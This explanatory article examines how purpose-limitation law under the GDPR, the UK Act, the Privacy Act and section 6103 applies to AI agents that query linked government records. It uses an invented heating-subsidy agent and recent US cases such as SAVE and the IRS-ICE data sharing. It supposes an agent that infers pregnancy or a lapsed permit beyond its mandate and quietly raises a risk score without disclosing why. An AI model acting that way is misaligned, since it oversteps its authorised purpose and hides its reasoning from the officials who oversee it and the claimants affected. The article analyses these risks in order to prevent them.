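# Keeping AI agents within purpose limits when they can query linked government datasets

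## What does it mean for an AI analyst to stay within its purpose?

Governments collect personal data for stated purposes. A tax office records incomes to assess tax, and a public health insurer records treatments to pay for them. Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an agency may not use data it collected for one purpose for another, incompatible purpose. Many governments now link their datasets so that an official can combine different agencies' records on the same person, and some have begun to give parts of their casework to AI. An AI analyst, or agent, is a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plans, writes and runs its own database queries to complete a task for an agency. Its mandate is that task and the legal purpose for which the agency gave it access.

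An AI agent stays within its purpose if everything it reads, concludes and passes on serves its mandate. Ordinary database permissions control only what it reads. Linked records make it difficult to limit what the agent concludes and passes on, because it can combine records from several agencies to infer facts that none of them recorded.

### An invented case: the energy-subsidy agent

Suppose a national energy agency pays part of poorer households' heating bills and uses an AI agent to decide claims. The scheme's rules base each decision on income, household size and address, and the agent may use only those facts. It can check them by querying four sets of linked records. Tax and benefits records show income, health-insurance records list the dependants on a policy, and vehicle records give a recent address.

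All four contain more information than the agent needs. A run of prenatal appointments in the health-insurance records suggests that the claimant is pregnant. A benefit that stopped on the day a residence permit expired suggests that the permit has lapsed. Neither conclusion is relevant to the claim. These are out-of-mandate inferences, meaning conclusions about a person that the agent's purpose does not authorise, even though it had permission to read the data behind them.

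A car at the same address whose owner is not on the claim is a harder case. It suggests that an unregistered adult lives there, and household size helps decide the claim. The agent may use the car as evidence if its mandate is to verify household size by any means, but not if its mandate is only to compare the declared number with the insurance policy. Many agencies will not write the mandate precisely enough to settle this.

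People who argue about such cases often run three questions together:

- May the agent open this record?
- May it draw this conclusion?
- May it act on the conclusion or pass it on?

In the pregnancy case, the answers are yes, no and no. An official who considers only access will find nothing wrong, because the agency deliberately opened every table to the agent. A critic with the same focus will want to close the health-insurance records, which the agent needs to check the dependants.

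Drawing a conclusion is also separate from acting on it. The agency might let the agent conclude from tax records that a claimant understated their income, but leave it to an official to refuse the claim. It would be more troubling if the agent acted on a conclusion without telling anyone. For example, it could give a claim a higher risk score because of the lapsed permit and never mention the permit in its output.

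### How agencies link records

The lightest form of linkage is the one-off match, in which two agencies compare lists to answer one question. *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (Venzke, 2025), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of a US programme that compares states' food-assistance rolls to find people who claim in more than one state. In the subsidy case, the energy agency would send the tax office a list of claimants and get back one income figure for each. The agencies would exchange no other data, so the form of the exchange would itself enforce the purpose.

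Larger schemes follow one of two models, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, compared in a July 2026 report. In a warehouse, agencies copy their records into a central database. In a federated system, each agency keeps its own database and lets the others query it. The models differ in who stores, updates and can withdraw the data, but according to the trade publication MeriTalk's account of the report, a federated system can do much of what a central database does. CDT therefore sees similar privacy risks in both. The security risks differ somewhat, because an intruder can take more data at once from a warehouse, while an agency in a federated system may lose some control over how others protect the data it sends them.

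For the subsidy agent, a warehouse and a federated system differ little, because in either one it can write a single query that joins a claimant's tax, health and vehicle records. Moving from matching to standing access of either kind is a larger change, because the agent then chooses the fields for each claim as it works, instead of officials choosing them before any data moves.

### What an agent adds to the same login

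A human analyst with the agent's login could open the same tables and reach the same conclusions. Humans also abuse such access. Venzke cites a police officer who agreed to search a state database in exchange for $5,000, and analysts who looked up former partners. The worry with an agent is its thoroughness rather than personal motives like these. It can easily read every record on every claimant, which a caseworker with a pile of claims would not bother to do.

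In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) survey privacy in what they call data agents, which are language-model agents that query, retrieve, transform, remember and act on data. When a model only answered questions, an operator could protect privacy in one place by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that a data agent removes this single checkpoint because it writes its own queries, chooses which sources to join and retrieves more than it returns. It also often holds broader permissions than any one task requires.

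An agent checking a subsidy claim might need information about the claimant's dependants, so it joins the claim to the health-insurance records. The query returns whole rows, including appointments, and the agent records two dependants and prenatal care since March in its working notes. It approves the claim and reports only a household of three. The report leaves out the prenatal care, but if the agent keeps its notes in memory, that detail can surface weeks later when another official asks about the same address. The text of a query can also disclose information, because a filter for prenatal care shows what the agent was looking for even if no rows come back.

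How much of this a human sees depends on the agent's autonomy. *Data Agents* (2026), another survey, sorts systems into six levels, from L0, with no agent, to L5, a projected agent that invents new methods of analysis. An L1 system answers single prompts and keeps nothing between them. An L2 system can work with databases and run code. An L3 agent assembles and runs whole sequences of data operations under human supervision. An L4 agent works unsupervised and monitors the data for problems on its own initiative.

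The subsidy agent belongs at L3 as long as an official supervises it. L4 is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation, because an agent that looks for issues in any data it can reach has no specific task by which to judge whether a query is relevant. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) uses the same scale to track both who does the work and who is accountable for it. In a benefits office, someone has to be able to tell a refused claimant why the agent read the records it did.

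### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s, holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. It can explain what goes wrong when a caseworker at the energy agency learns of the claimant's pregnancy, even though the clinic and insurer already know. A theory that treats privacy as secrecy has trouble explaining this. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). The table compares the flow that the claimant expected with the one that the agent would create by mentioning the pregnancy in a case file.

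| Parameter | The clinic's bill | The agent's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Clinic | Subsidy agent |
| Recipient | Health insurer | Caseworker at the energy agency |
| Subject | Claimant | Claimant |
| Information type | Charges for prenatal appointments | "Probably pregnant" |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, so that the insurer can pay | Without the claimant's knowledge, in a file about heating bills |

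Only the subject stays the same. The information type changes in a way that only inference can change it. The clinic sent charges, and the agent inferred from them a statement about the claimant's body that nobody had submitted. Lahjouji and Colaco write that the theory provides the vocabulary for judging whether an agent should share something it has technical permission to share.

Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be justified even if it breaks existing norms, provided that it serves the ends of the setting, and important moral and political values, better than the old flow did. Governments that want to link data to catch fraud are in effect making that argument. The theory helps less when a conclusion never leaves the agent's notes, because no new recipient has learned anything. One can reply that the objectionable flow took place earlier, when the appointments passed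 from the insurer's records to an agent working for the energy agency, and that the same five parameters apply to that flow too.

### The push to link US government data

The main recent case comes from the United States. On 20 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which directs agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, data and IT systems. The order covers sharing and consolidation within and between agencies. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, including data held by third parties. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change guidance that stood in the way. Each directive on access applies "to the maximum extent consistent with law". In December 2025, Representative Erin Houchin introduced the U.S.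 House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to write the order into statute.

The order's stated purpose is to identify and eliminate waste, fraud and abuse. This would be a weak limit on an agent, because almost any record might help expose a false claim.

There are still substantial reasons to share data. One is to reduce improper federal payments, which the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) put at an estimated $236 billion in fiscal 2023. Of these, 74% were overpayments, including some to people who had died. The total also includes bad record-keeping, so it does not measure fraud alone. The other reason is better service, since an agency that can look up a claimant's income doesn't need to ask for payslips. CDT accepts that limited, targeted sharing can cut paperwork and help prevent fraud.

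Critics fear the other uses that linked data would make possible. Venzke warns that officials could search dossiers on nearly everyone in the country for gun records or donations to political causes, and that future presidents of either party would inherit those dossiers. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says that governments separated much of this data on purpose, partly to stop one branch from using it to punish people.

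SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status, has already been repurposed. It once covered only people born abroad, but it can now return information on US-born citizens. Several states have run their entire voter rolls through it, more than 33 million voters by September 2025, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit tries to block the Trump administration's efforts* (2025). In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) count this among three waves of consolidation that they call unlawful. Courts have begun to rule on the question.

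Linked data can also be wrong. Venzke reports that in 2024 a tool for transferring tax data gave incorrect incomes for about 15% of federal student-aid applications. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump set up in 2025, reportedly found 120-year-olds drawing social security. Venzke attributes this to the staff not knowing how an old system handles missing dates. An agent could misread a field in the same way, so the claimant whose permit appears to have lapsed may hold a valid one.

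Both camps accept that agencies should sometimes compare records, so they agree on more than their language suggests. Venzke's alternative is to link records temporarily for a particular project, an approach that a federal commission preferred to a single national clearinghouse. The fraud figures are a good reason to check particular fields against each other, but a much weaker reason to allow standing access to everything.

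### What AI does with government records so far

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began using AI agents in November 2025. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) describes a Salesforce product that summarises and searches case files for the agency's lawyers, appeals office and taxpayer advocates. A Salesforce executive said the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. A year later the IRS was piloting a tool for suspected fraud cases, which is meant to summarise what a taxpayer sends in, build a case and pass it to an employee to decide. The official who described the pilot in Bracken's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) also complained of "legislative and regulatory constraints" on sharing data across agencies and hoped for a breakthrough.

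Other contracts concern the underlying data. The Intercept (2026) reported from contract records that IRS criminal investigators have combined dozens of datasets on a platform from the analytics company Palantir since 2018. Palantir is also building a software layer to make IRS data "easily accessible to any app", in the words of a document quoted in 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS*. An AI agent could be such an app, though the passages 404 Media quotes do not mention AI agents.

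The closest thing to AI working on another agency's data is ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it may deport. It receives addresses from the federal health department, among other sources, according to internal material that 404 Media obtained. Its generative AI extracts information from documents such as warrants. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, decided that ELITE is not a "high-impact" use of AI. It reasoned that the tool outputs only standardised addresses and that these are not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* quotes a former White House adviser who found the rating "jarring". The department considered the type of information but not who receives it, and an address that a patient gave to a health programme serves a different purpose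 when an officer uses it to plan an arrest.

In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, also gave ICE a file on millions of people, many of them outside the groups whose data a court order allowed it to share. LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the file to Palantir. ICE was supposed to delete the file, but a search months later found that half a dozen users still had copies. Palantir says it has purged the data, and LAist does not report that the file was ever in ELITE.

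The single database open to AI queries is still only a fear. Guariglia and Trujillo wrote "perhaps AI-queryable", and the government disputes that it is building a master database. None of these accounts describes an agent that chooses how to join several agencies' records and decides a person's claim, as the invented subsidy agent does.

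## What does the law allow an agency to do with data collected for something else?

European and US law both let an agency reuse personal data for a purpose compatible with the original one, and in both systems the legislature can authorise incompatible uses. They differ in how an agency must test compatibility and in whom the rules protect. The United States also has separate secrecy laws for particular kinds of record. The law on tax returns led to a September 2026 ruling on automated sharing between agencies, which bears directly on what an AI agent could do.

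### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 5(1)(b) requires them to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible, subject to safeguards. An energy ministry can therefore use old subsidy claims to estimate next winter's demand, even though it collected them to administer the subsidy.

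For any other new purpose, the agency turns to Article 6(4). It can skip the compatibility test if the person has consented to the new use, or if EU or national law authorises it. Otherwise it must consider at least these factors:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, with extra caution about sensitive kinds such as health records and criminal convictions
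- the possible consequences for the person
- any safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose no statute covers the tax office's dealings with the energy agency in the subsidy case. The link between assessing tax and paying for heating is weak, though both depend on income. People must report their income to the tax office, which counts against reuse, but anyone who applies for an income-tested subsidy can expect a check. Reuse may lead to a refused claim. The last factor is safeguards, which are strong if the tax office returns only one income figure, whereas giving an AI agent a standing login to the whole tax file leaves hardly any. Conscientious officials could weigh these factors and disagree, which is a good reason to cover regular sharing by statute.

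The EU's Court of Justice applied the test in *Digi* (2022), a case about a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' records into a test database to repair a fault. The court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and considered what customers could legitimately expect. It found such a link between running tests and serving the customers, but held that the company could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. An agent's working notes are similar copies, so even if the agent had good reason to read a claimant's insurance record, the agency would need a separate reason to keep the notes after the decision.

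A national law can also authorise a use that is incompatible with the original purpose, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way, in a democratic society, to protect one of the objectives in Article 23. These include public security, the prosecution of crime, and important public interests such as taxation and social security. Purpose limitation in Europe therefore restricts officials acting without a statute more than it restricts parliaments. The statute also limits what an agent may do with the data. If it authorises checks on household income, it does not authorise a check on anyone's residence permit, even when both facts are in the same benefits record.

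### Tax data and a health insurer: the *Bara* case

In *Bara* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a data transfer almost the same as the one in the subsidy case. The Romanian tax authority had passed the declared incomes of self-employed people to the national health insurance fund, which then billed them for unpaid contributions. Smaranda Bara and others sued because nobody had told them about the transfer.

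Romanian law required public bodies to send the fund whatever it needed to establish who was insured. The court noted that this did not include income, since people with no taxable income could also be insured. The two agencies had settled the details in a protocol they never officially published. The court held that EU law did not allow public bodies to share and use personal data in this way without informing the people concerned. The unpublished protocol could not create an exception because it was not a legislative measure.

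The court decided the case under the directive that preceded the GDPR. It ruled on whether people had been properly informed, not whether collecting health contributions was a purpose compatible with assessing tax. The GDPR keeps the duty to inform people before using their data for a new purpose, but exempts a recipient if a law expressly provides for it to obtain the data and protects people's legitimate interests. Such a law could therefore have spared the Romanian agencies from notifying each person.

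An AI agent makes that drafting harder. The energy agency can tell claimants, or a parliament can write into law, that the agency will check incomes with the tax office and dependants with the health insurer, but neither can describe in advance a join that the agent will select halfway through a case. If the agent may choose freely among linked tables, the notice has to be either incomplete or so broad that claimants learn very little from it.

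### Changes in Britain and Brussels

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since loosened the rule on reuse. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the compatibility factors in a new Article 8A and adds an annex of purposes that automatically count as compatible. These purposes include detecting, investigating or preventing crime, assessing or collecting tax, and safeguarding vulnerable people. Ministers can add to the annex by regulation. An agency that relies on the annex must still show that the new use is necessary for the listed purpose and has a lawful basis. But it no longer has to weigh what people expected when they handed over the data, the part of the test that most resembles contextual integrity.

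The European Commission was more cautious in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. The package would confirm that research, statistics and archiving are compatible with the original purpose, without an assessment of the factors in Article 6(4). It does not include a list like the British one for crime or tax.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discussed AI agents in a January 2026 report. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* applies existing principles to agents and does not propose new ones. Organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and they must have a clear purpose at each stage of development and use. The ICO warns that some may be tempted to define a purpose broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. "Administering energy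 support" would be such a purpose. An auditor could test a query against a narrower one, such as "verifying the declared income, household size and address of people who claim the heating subsidy".

Purpose also determines how much data the agent may have. The UK's data-minimisation rule requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The ICO concludes that an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. It compares this to the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each user only the permissions a task requires. Developers can also mask personal data, or make the agent ask a human before it opens certain records.

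The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how far to take this. Many wanted a user or organisation to choose in advance what an agent may see for each purpose, and some would widen access once the system had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents more context from the start, because it helps them perform better and personalise results. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a personal assistant whose user can choose what to share. It is much weaker for the subsidy agent, because the claimant has no say in which tables the agency opens and the scheme's rules already list the relevant facts.

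The ICO also expects that agents may seek out new personal information or repurpose old information in ways their developers didn't plan. Agents may infer sensitive facts, such as a health condition, even when the organisation's purpose has nothing to do with health. The ICO tells organisations to assess that possibility beforehand, and then either find a legal ground for such inferences or technically prevent the agent from making and using them. Only the second option is realistic for the subsidy agent, because it would be hard to argue that deciding a claim for heating costs requires knowing who is pregnant.

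### The US Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from disclosing a record about a person without that person's written consent, with some exceptions. One, often called the "need to know" exception, allows disclosure to the agency's own officers and employees who need the record to perform their duties. Another allows disclosure outside the agency for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish its routine uses in the Federal Register.

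The GDPR and the Privacy Act both use the word "compatible", but Congress gave US agencies no list of factors to weigh. An agency drafts its own routine uses and, unless someone sues, decides for itself whether they are compatible. Courts have interpreted the word differently. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a meaningful degree of convergence between the reasons for gathering and disclosing the information. It ruled against naval investigators who had sent a reservist's file to his civilian employer. In 1993, another appeals court suggested that a disclosure might be compatible as long as it did not frustrate the original purpose. Under that interpretation, an agency could share almost anything that did not make its own programme harder to run.

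The need-to-know exception was also disputed in 2025, when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sought access to Social Security records to look for fraud. Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander blocked this with a preliminary injunction. According to The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*, she wrote that DOGE was on a fishing expedition "in search of a fraud epidemic, based on little more than suspicion". She found that the unions and retirees who had sued would probably win under the Privacy Act. The full appeals court voted 9 to 6 to leave the injunction in place, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June 2025. Its short order let the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration use the records for its work while the case continued, and did not explain how the need-to-know exception applied.

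The dispute is about how specific a need has to be. If "looking for fraud" is a duty, an employee assigned to it arguably needs every record. But if the employee needs a reason to open each person's file, a search of the whole database fails the test. The same ambiguity would arise with an AI agent. Congress wrote the exception for officers and employees, so an agency would presumably justify an agent's access by the duties of the official it works for. An official who decides heating claims has a narrow need, but one who looks for waste across the government could claim a need with no obvious limit.

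The Act also covers only records about US citizens and permanent residents, according to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), a report by the Congressional Research Service. It generally doesn't protect people who are on temporary visas or have no legal status. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to people regardless of their nationality.

### Matching programmes

Agencies began comparing their databases soon after the Privacy Act passed. In 1977 the federal health and welfare department ran Project Match, which compared the government's payroll with the rolls of a welfare programme to find employees receiving improper payments. By 1988 a House committee reported that it knew of no computer match that the Act's disclosure rules had prevented.

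Congress responded that year with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. It applies to a matching programme, which is a computerised comparison of records to determine eligibility for federal benefits, recover payments under those programmes, or check records of federal personnel. The law does not authorise any match. It regulates matches for which an agency already has authority under some other law, and it imposes four main requirements:

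1. The agencies sign a written agreement and make it available to the public. It has to state the purpose and legal authority of the match and describe the records, down to each data element the agencies will use.
2. A data integrity board, a group of senior officials inside each agency, approves the agreement and oversees the programme. The agencies also have to weigh its costs against its benefits.
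3. The agencies notify people that they may use their information in a match.
4. Before an agency cuts or refuses a benefit because of a match, it verifies the information and gives the person a chance to contest it.

If the invented subsidy were a federal US benefit, the agent's comparison of tax, health-insurance and vehicle records would look very much like a matching programme. It would then be hard to meet the first requirement with an agent that chooses its own joins. Officials could write an agreement for a fixed set of fields and configure the agent to use only those, but the agent would lose much of the flexibility that makes an agency want one. An agreement that listed every column in every linked table might satisfy the wording, but it would defeat the purpose of having a list.

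The fourth requirement suits agents better, and a benefits office would do well to adopt it even where the law does not require it. A car registered at the claimant's address might belong to an adult who lives there, or to a former tenant who never updated the record. Under the matching law, the office would have to check who lives there and let the claimant reply before it could refuse the claim.

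Many searches fall outside these rules. The Congressional Research Service lists exceptions for research and statistics, law enforcement, tax administration, and some work by inspectors general against fraud, waste and abuse. Federal auditors also found that agencies interpreted the law's scope differently, partly because the White House budget office's guidance was unclear. Agencies can still work within the law. For example, under a 2022 agreement, the Justice Department sends the IRS the names and Social Security numbers of people who owe the government money, and the IRS returns their mailing addresses so that the department can sue them.

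### SAVE and the 1996 override

Another statute can remove the Privacy Act's protection altogether. This probably happened with SAVE, the immigration-status system that the government has repurposed to check voter rolls, though litigation is ongoing.

Congress created SAVE in 1986 to check the status of noncitizens who applied for certain benefits. For nearly four decades it mainly searched the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) immigration records, usually for one person at a time. *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an order of the D.C. Circuit appeals court, describes how DHS connected the system to Social Security records in 2025 and let users search for many people at once. When a state election office now uploads a list of voters, DHS passes it to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether the details match its records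 and whether each person is a citizen, is dead or was born abroad. If the office supplied only part of a social security number, the administration sends DHS the full number for DHS's records. A citizenship check can therefore leave DHS with data that the election office didn't supply or need.

The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, sued with a privacy organisation and several citizens. On 22 June 2026 a federal district court in Washington ordered the government to dismantle the modified system. Campaign Legal Center, which supported the plaintiffs, says in its summary, *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion*, that the court found breaches of the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on administrative procedure. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal, partly because the government had raised its main arguments about the Social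 Security Act only after losing.

The Supreme Court then granted the government a stay on 25 September, by six votes to three according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority relied on section 1373, a provision from a 1996 immigration law. It bars government bodies and officials from restricting the exchange of information about a person's citizenship or immigration status with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority reasoned that Congress must therefore have authorised DHS to request and receive such information, because otherwise an official would have to break either section 1373 by withholding the data or the Privacy Act by sending it.

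Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson answered in dissent that section 1373 restrains agencies and officials, who are not the ones restricting a disclosure when Congress itself has restricted it. The majority called this distinction illusory. Jackson's reading has the advantage of keeping Congress's own privacy laws in force, whereas the majority's means that a 1996 clause silently overrode them for a whole category of information. The majority's reading better fits the broad words "any other provision." It prevails for now, but the stay rests on a prediction about who will win the appeal, which is still undecided.

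One plaintiff in the case is a naturalised citizen whose Social Security record does not show her citizenship. The Supreme Court accepted that she had probably suffered enough of an injury to sue, because without the lower court's ruling she would likely have had to provide more proof of citizenship. Even if the query were lawful, an agent that treated the record as conclusive would get her status wrong.

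### Tax returns

Congress gave tax records stronger protection in 1976, in response to the Nixon White House's use of government power against people on its "enemies list". Under section 6103 of the tax code, returns and the information in them are confidential unless the code itself provides an exception. The IRS cannot create an exception by publishing a notice, the way it can create a routine use under the Privacy Act.

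One exception covers investigations of crimes unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must ask in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the legal authority for the investigation and the specific reason why the information may be relevant. The IRS may disclose the information only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and they may use it only for that investigation. The exception excludes most of what taxpayers themselves file, but it does cover a person's name, address and taxpayer number.

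In April 2025 the IRS and DHS signed a memorandum under which ICE, the immigration-enforcement agency within DHS, could use this exception to ask for addresses. The stated targets were people under criminal investigation for failing to leave after a removal order. Under IRS manuals, a request for an address alone had long been invalid. Four immigrant and community groups sued, and on 24 February 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused them a preliminary injunction. Judge Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, wrote that the statute clearly permits the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request, regardless of the manuals. The court considered the memorandum only as written, and expressly gave no opinion on what the two agencies had done since signing it.

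The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people. The IRS returned 47,289 addresses, and a single ICE employee received all the results. For about 90% of those addresses, the IRS had matched the name and taxpayer number but never compared the address ICE supplied with its own records. Its software only required the address field to contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode. Some entries read "Unknown Address" or had no street name. The IRS later estimated that ICE's file had incomplete or insufficient address details for fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed.

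An agency requesting a person's address from tax records must already supply an address for that person. Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, explains that this requirement ensures the government can open confidential tax records only for people it has already specifically identified. Without it, an agency could send in a list of names and use the tax system as a directory.

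On 8 September 2026 the same appeals court upheld an injunction against the IRS procedure. It found that the procedure probably broke section 6103 in at least two ways, by not requiring ICE to submit an actual address and by not limiting disclosure to people personally and directly engaged in an investigation. The government had argued that an employee could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of the data. The district court had already rejected this argument, holding that someone who merely relays information does not qualify. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for the appeals court that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

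The two appeal rulings are compatible. The February court accepted that ICE may ask for addresses alone, and the September court held that each request must still meet the legal conditions. This matters for agents because it is easy to turn a legal condition into a check on format. The IRS had promised in the memorandum to review every request for completeness and validity, but the software reduced part of that review to counting digits. A language model could easily do better and reject "Unknown Address". But it could not determine from a datafile whether the person receiving the results was really working on each of 47,000 investigations, so somebody would have to supply that information and be answerable for it.

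The injunction lets the IRS make lawful disclosures if it notifies the district court first. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the appeals judges thought this notice requirement reasonable because unlawful disclosures would be hard or impossible to undo. The judges also warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure.

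In a separate case, a Massachusetts court has barred ICE and DHS from using the data they already received. The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 October 2026, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

### One request under both systems

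Suppose immigration officers ask the energy agency for the current addresses of subsidy claimants whose residence permits may have lapsed. The AI agent could answer the request with one query.

Under the GDPR, the agency would first look for consent and find none. Almost all the compatibility factors then weigh against disclosure. Paying heating bills has no real link with deportation, and claimants gave their details to an office that offered them help. A list of addresses selected by immigration status reveals far more than a single address, which is not sensitive in itself. The consequences could include detention, and other migrants might stop claiming help to which they are entitled. Safeguards such as encryption do little to protect people when the disclosure is meant to find them. The agency would therefore have to refuse unless a statute authorised the transfer.

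Some countries' laws require disclosure. Section 87 of Germany's Residence Act, for example, requires most public bodies to notify the immigration authorities if they learn in the course of their duties of a foreigner who lacks the required permit. Under such a law, a heating office whose agent works out more than its task requires could have to report people to those authorities. An office whose agent reads only income, household size and address would have nothing to report. In Britain, immigration officers might instead rely on the new annex, because knowingly overstaying a visa is a crime and preventing or investigating crime now counts as a compatible use. They would still have to show that they needed the addresses for that purpose, which would be harder for a bulk list than for a named suspect.

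In the United States, whether an agency may reuse an address collected for another purpose depends on the claimant and on where the agency got the address. For vehicle records, the main federal law is the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which allows disclosure to government agencies for their official functions.

| Source of the address | Main federal rule | Could the energy agency pass it to immigration officers? |
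|---|---|---|
| Claim form of a citizen or permanent resident | Privacy Act | Yes, under a compatible routine use, or if the head of the other agency requests it in writing for a specified law-enforcement activity |
| Claim form of anyone else | None in the Privacy Act | The Privacy Act would not prevent it |
| Tax records | Section 6103 | No, unless an exception in the tax code applies |
| State vehicle records | Driver's Privacy Protection Act | Generally yes |

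The Privacy Act gives the least protection to the people the officers are most likely to be looking for. It fully protects permanent residents but does not cover someone whose temporary permit has expired. The matching law would probably not protect that person either, because the search is not meant to decide a benefit and law enforcement has its own exception.

All four rows of the table could refer to the same flat. If the agent copies "latest known address" into a case file without recording its source, the agency can no longer tell whether it is holding tax information. An official who later sends the file to ICE might then unknowingly break section 6103. To follow these rules, the agency would have to record where each value came from and keep that record for at least as long as it keeps the value.

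Section 1373 covers citizenship and immigration status, and a federal appeals court in California held in 2019 that it does not extend to details such as a person's address. If the officers asked the energy agency only which claimants had lapsed permits, not where they lived, the Supreme Court's reasoning in the SAVE case would favour disclosure. It is less clear whether that would include a lapse the agent had only inferred.

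## Do purpose limits cover facts that are only inferred?

Data-protection rules mostly apply when an agency collects a record or passes it on. The subsidy agent does neither when it infers that a claimant's residence permit has lapsed. It draws the inference from rows it is allowed to read, none of which records the lapse.

European law covers inferred facts better than US law. The GDPR applies to any "processing" of personal data, which includes combining and using it, and a conclusion about an identifiable person is usually personal data too. It is harder to say whether some inferences need their own justification, beyond the one for reading the data. Courts in Luxembourg, Germany and the Netherlands have each answered part of that question.

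### Sensitive facts in ordinary data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation, religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided whether the prohibition extends to data from which such a fact can only be inferred.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its Chief Ethics Commission published much of each declaration online. Each declaration had to name the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. The director of an environmental organisation failed to file a declaration and argued that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name. Lithuanian law kept sensitive data off the website, but it did not treat a partner's name as sensitive.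 Yet if a male director named a man as his partner, anyone who read the declaration could infer the director's sexual orientation.

Article 9 of the GDPR refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions, which could include indirect clues, but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a closer link. The court declined to distinguish between the two terms because the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" a person's health status, and because a narrow reading would weaken protection against especially serious intrusions. It therefore held that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

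The formal answer covers only publication on a public authority's website and mentions only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions and union membership. The judges also thought it far less intrusive for the commission to check declarations itself than to publish them, so the case gives little guidance on inferences that an agency does not publish.

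Later rulings have gone further. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), a case about browsing data, the court held that data is sensitive if it could reveal sensitive information. According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, this applies even if the information is wrong or the company did not intend to learn it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data, although nobody had published them. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had wanted this to depend on context, because a person who buys medicine without a prescription may be buying it for someone else. The court rejected that approach, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* describes. PPC Land's *German court finds shopping cart data may qualify as sensitive under GDPR* reports that a court in Wiesbaden has since relied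 on the ruling in a dispute over shopping-cart data, refusing to limit Article 9 to cases where someone processes data specifically to reveal health or sex life.

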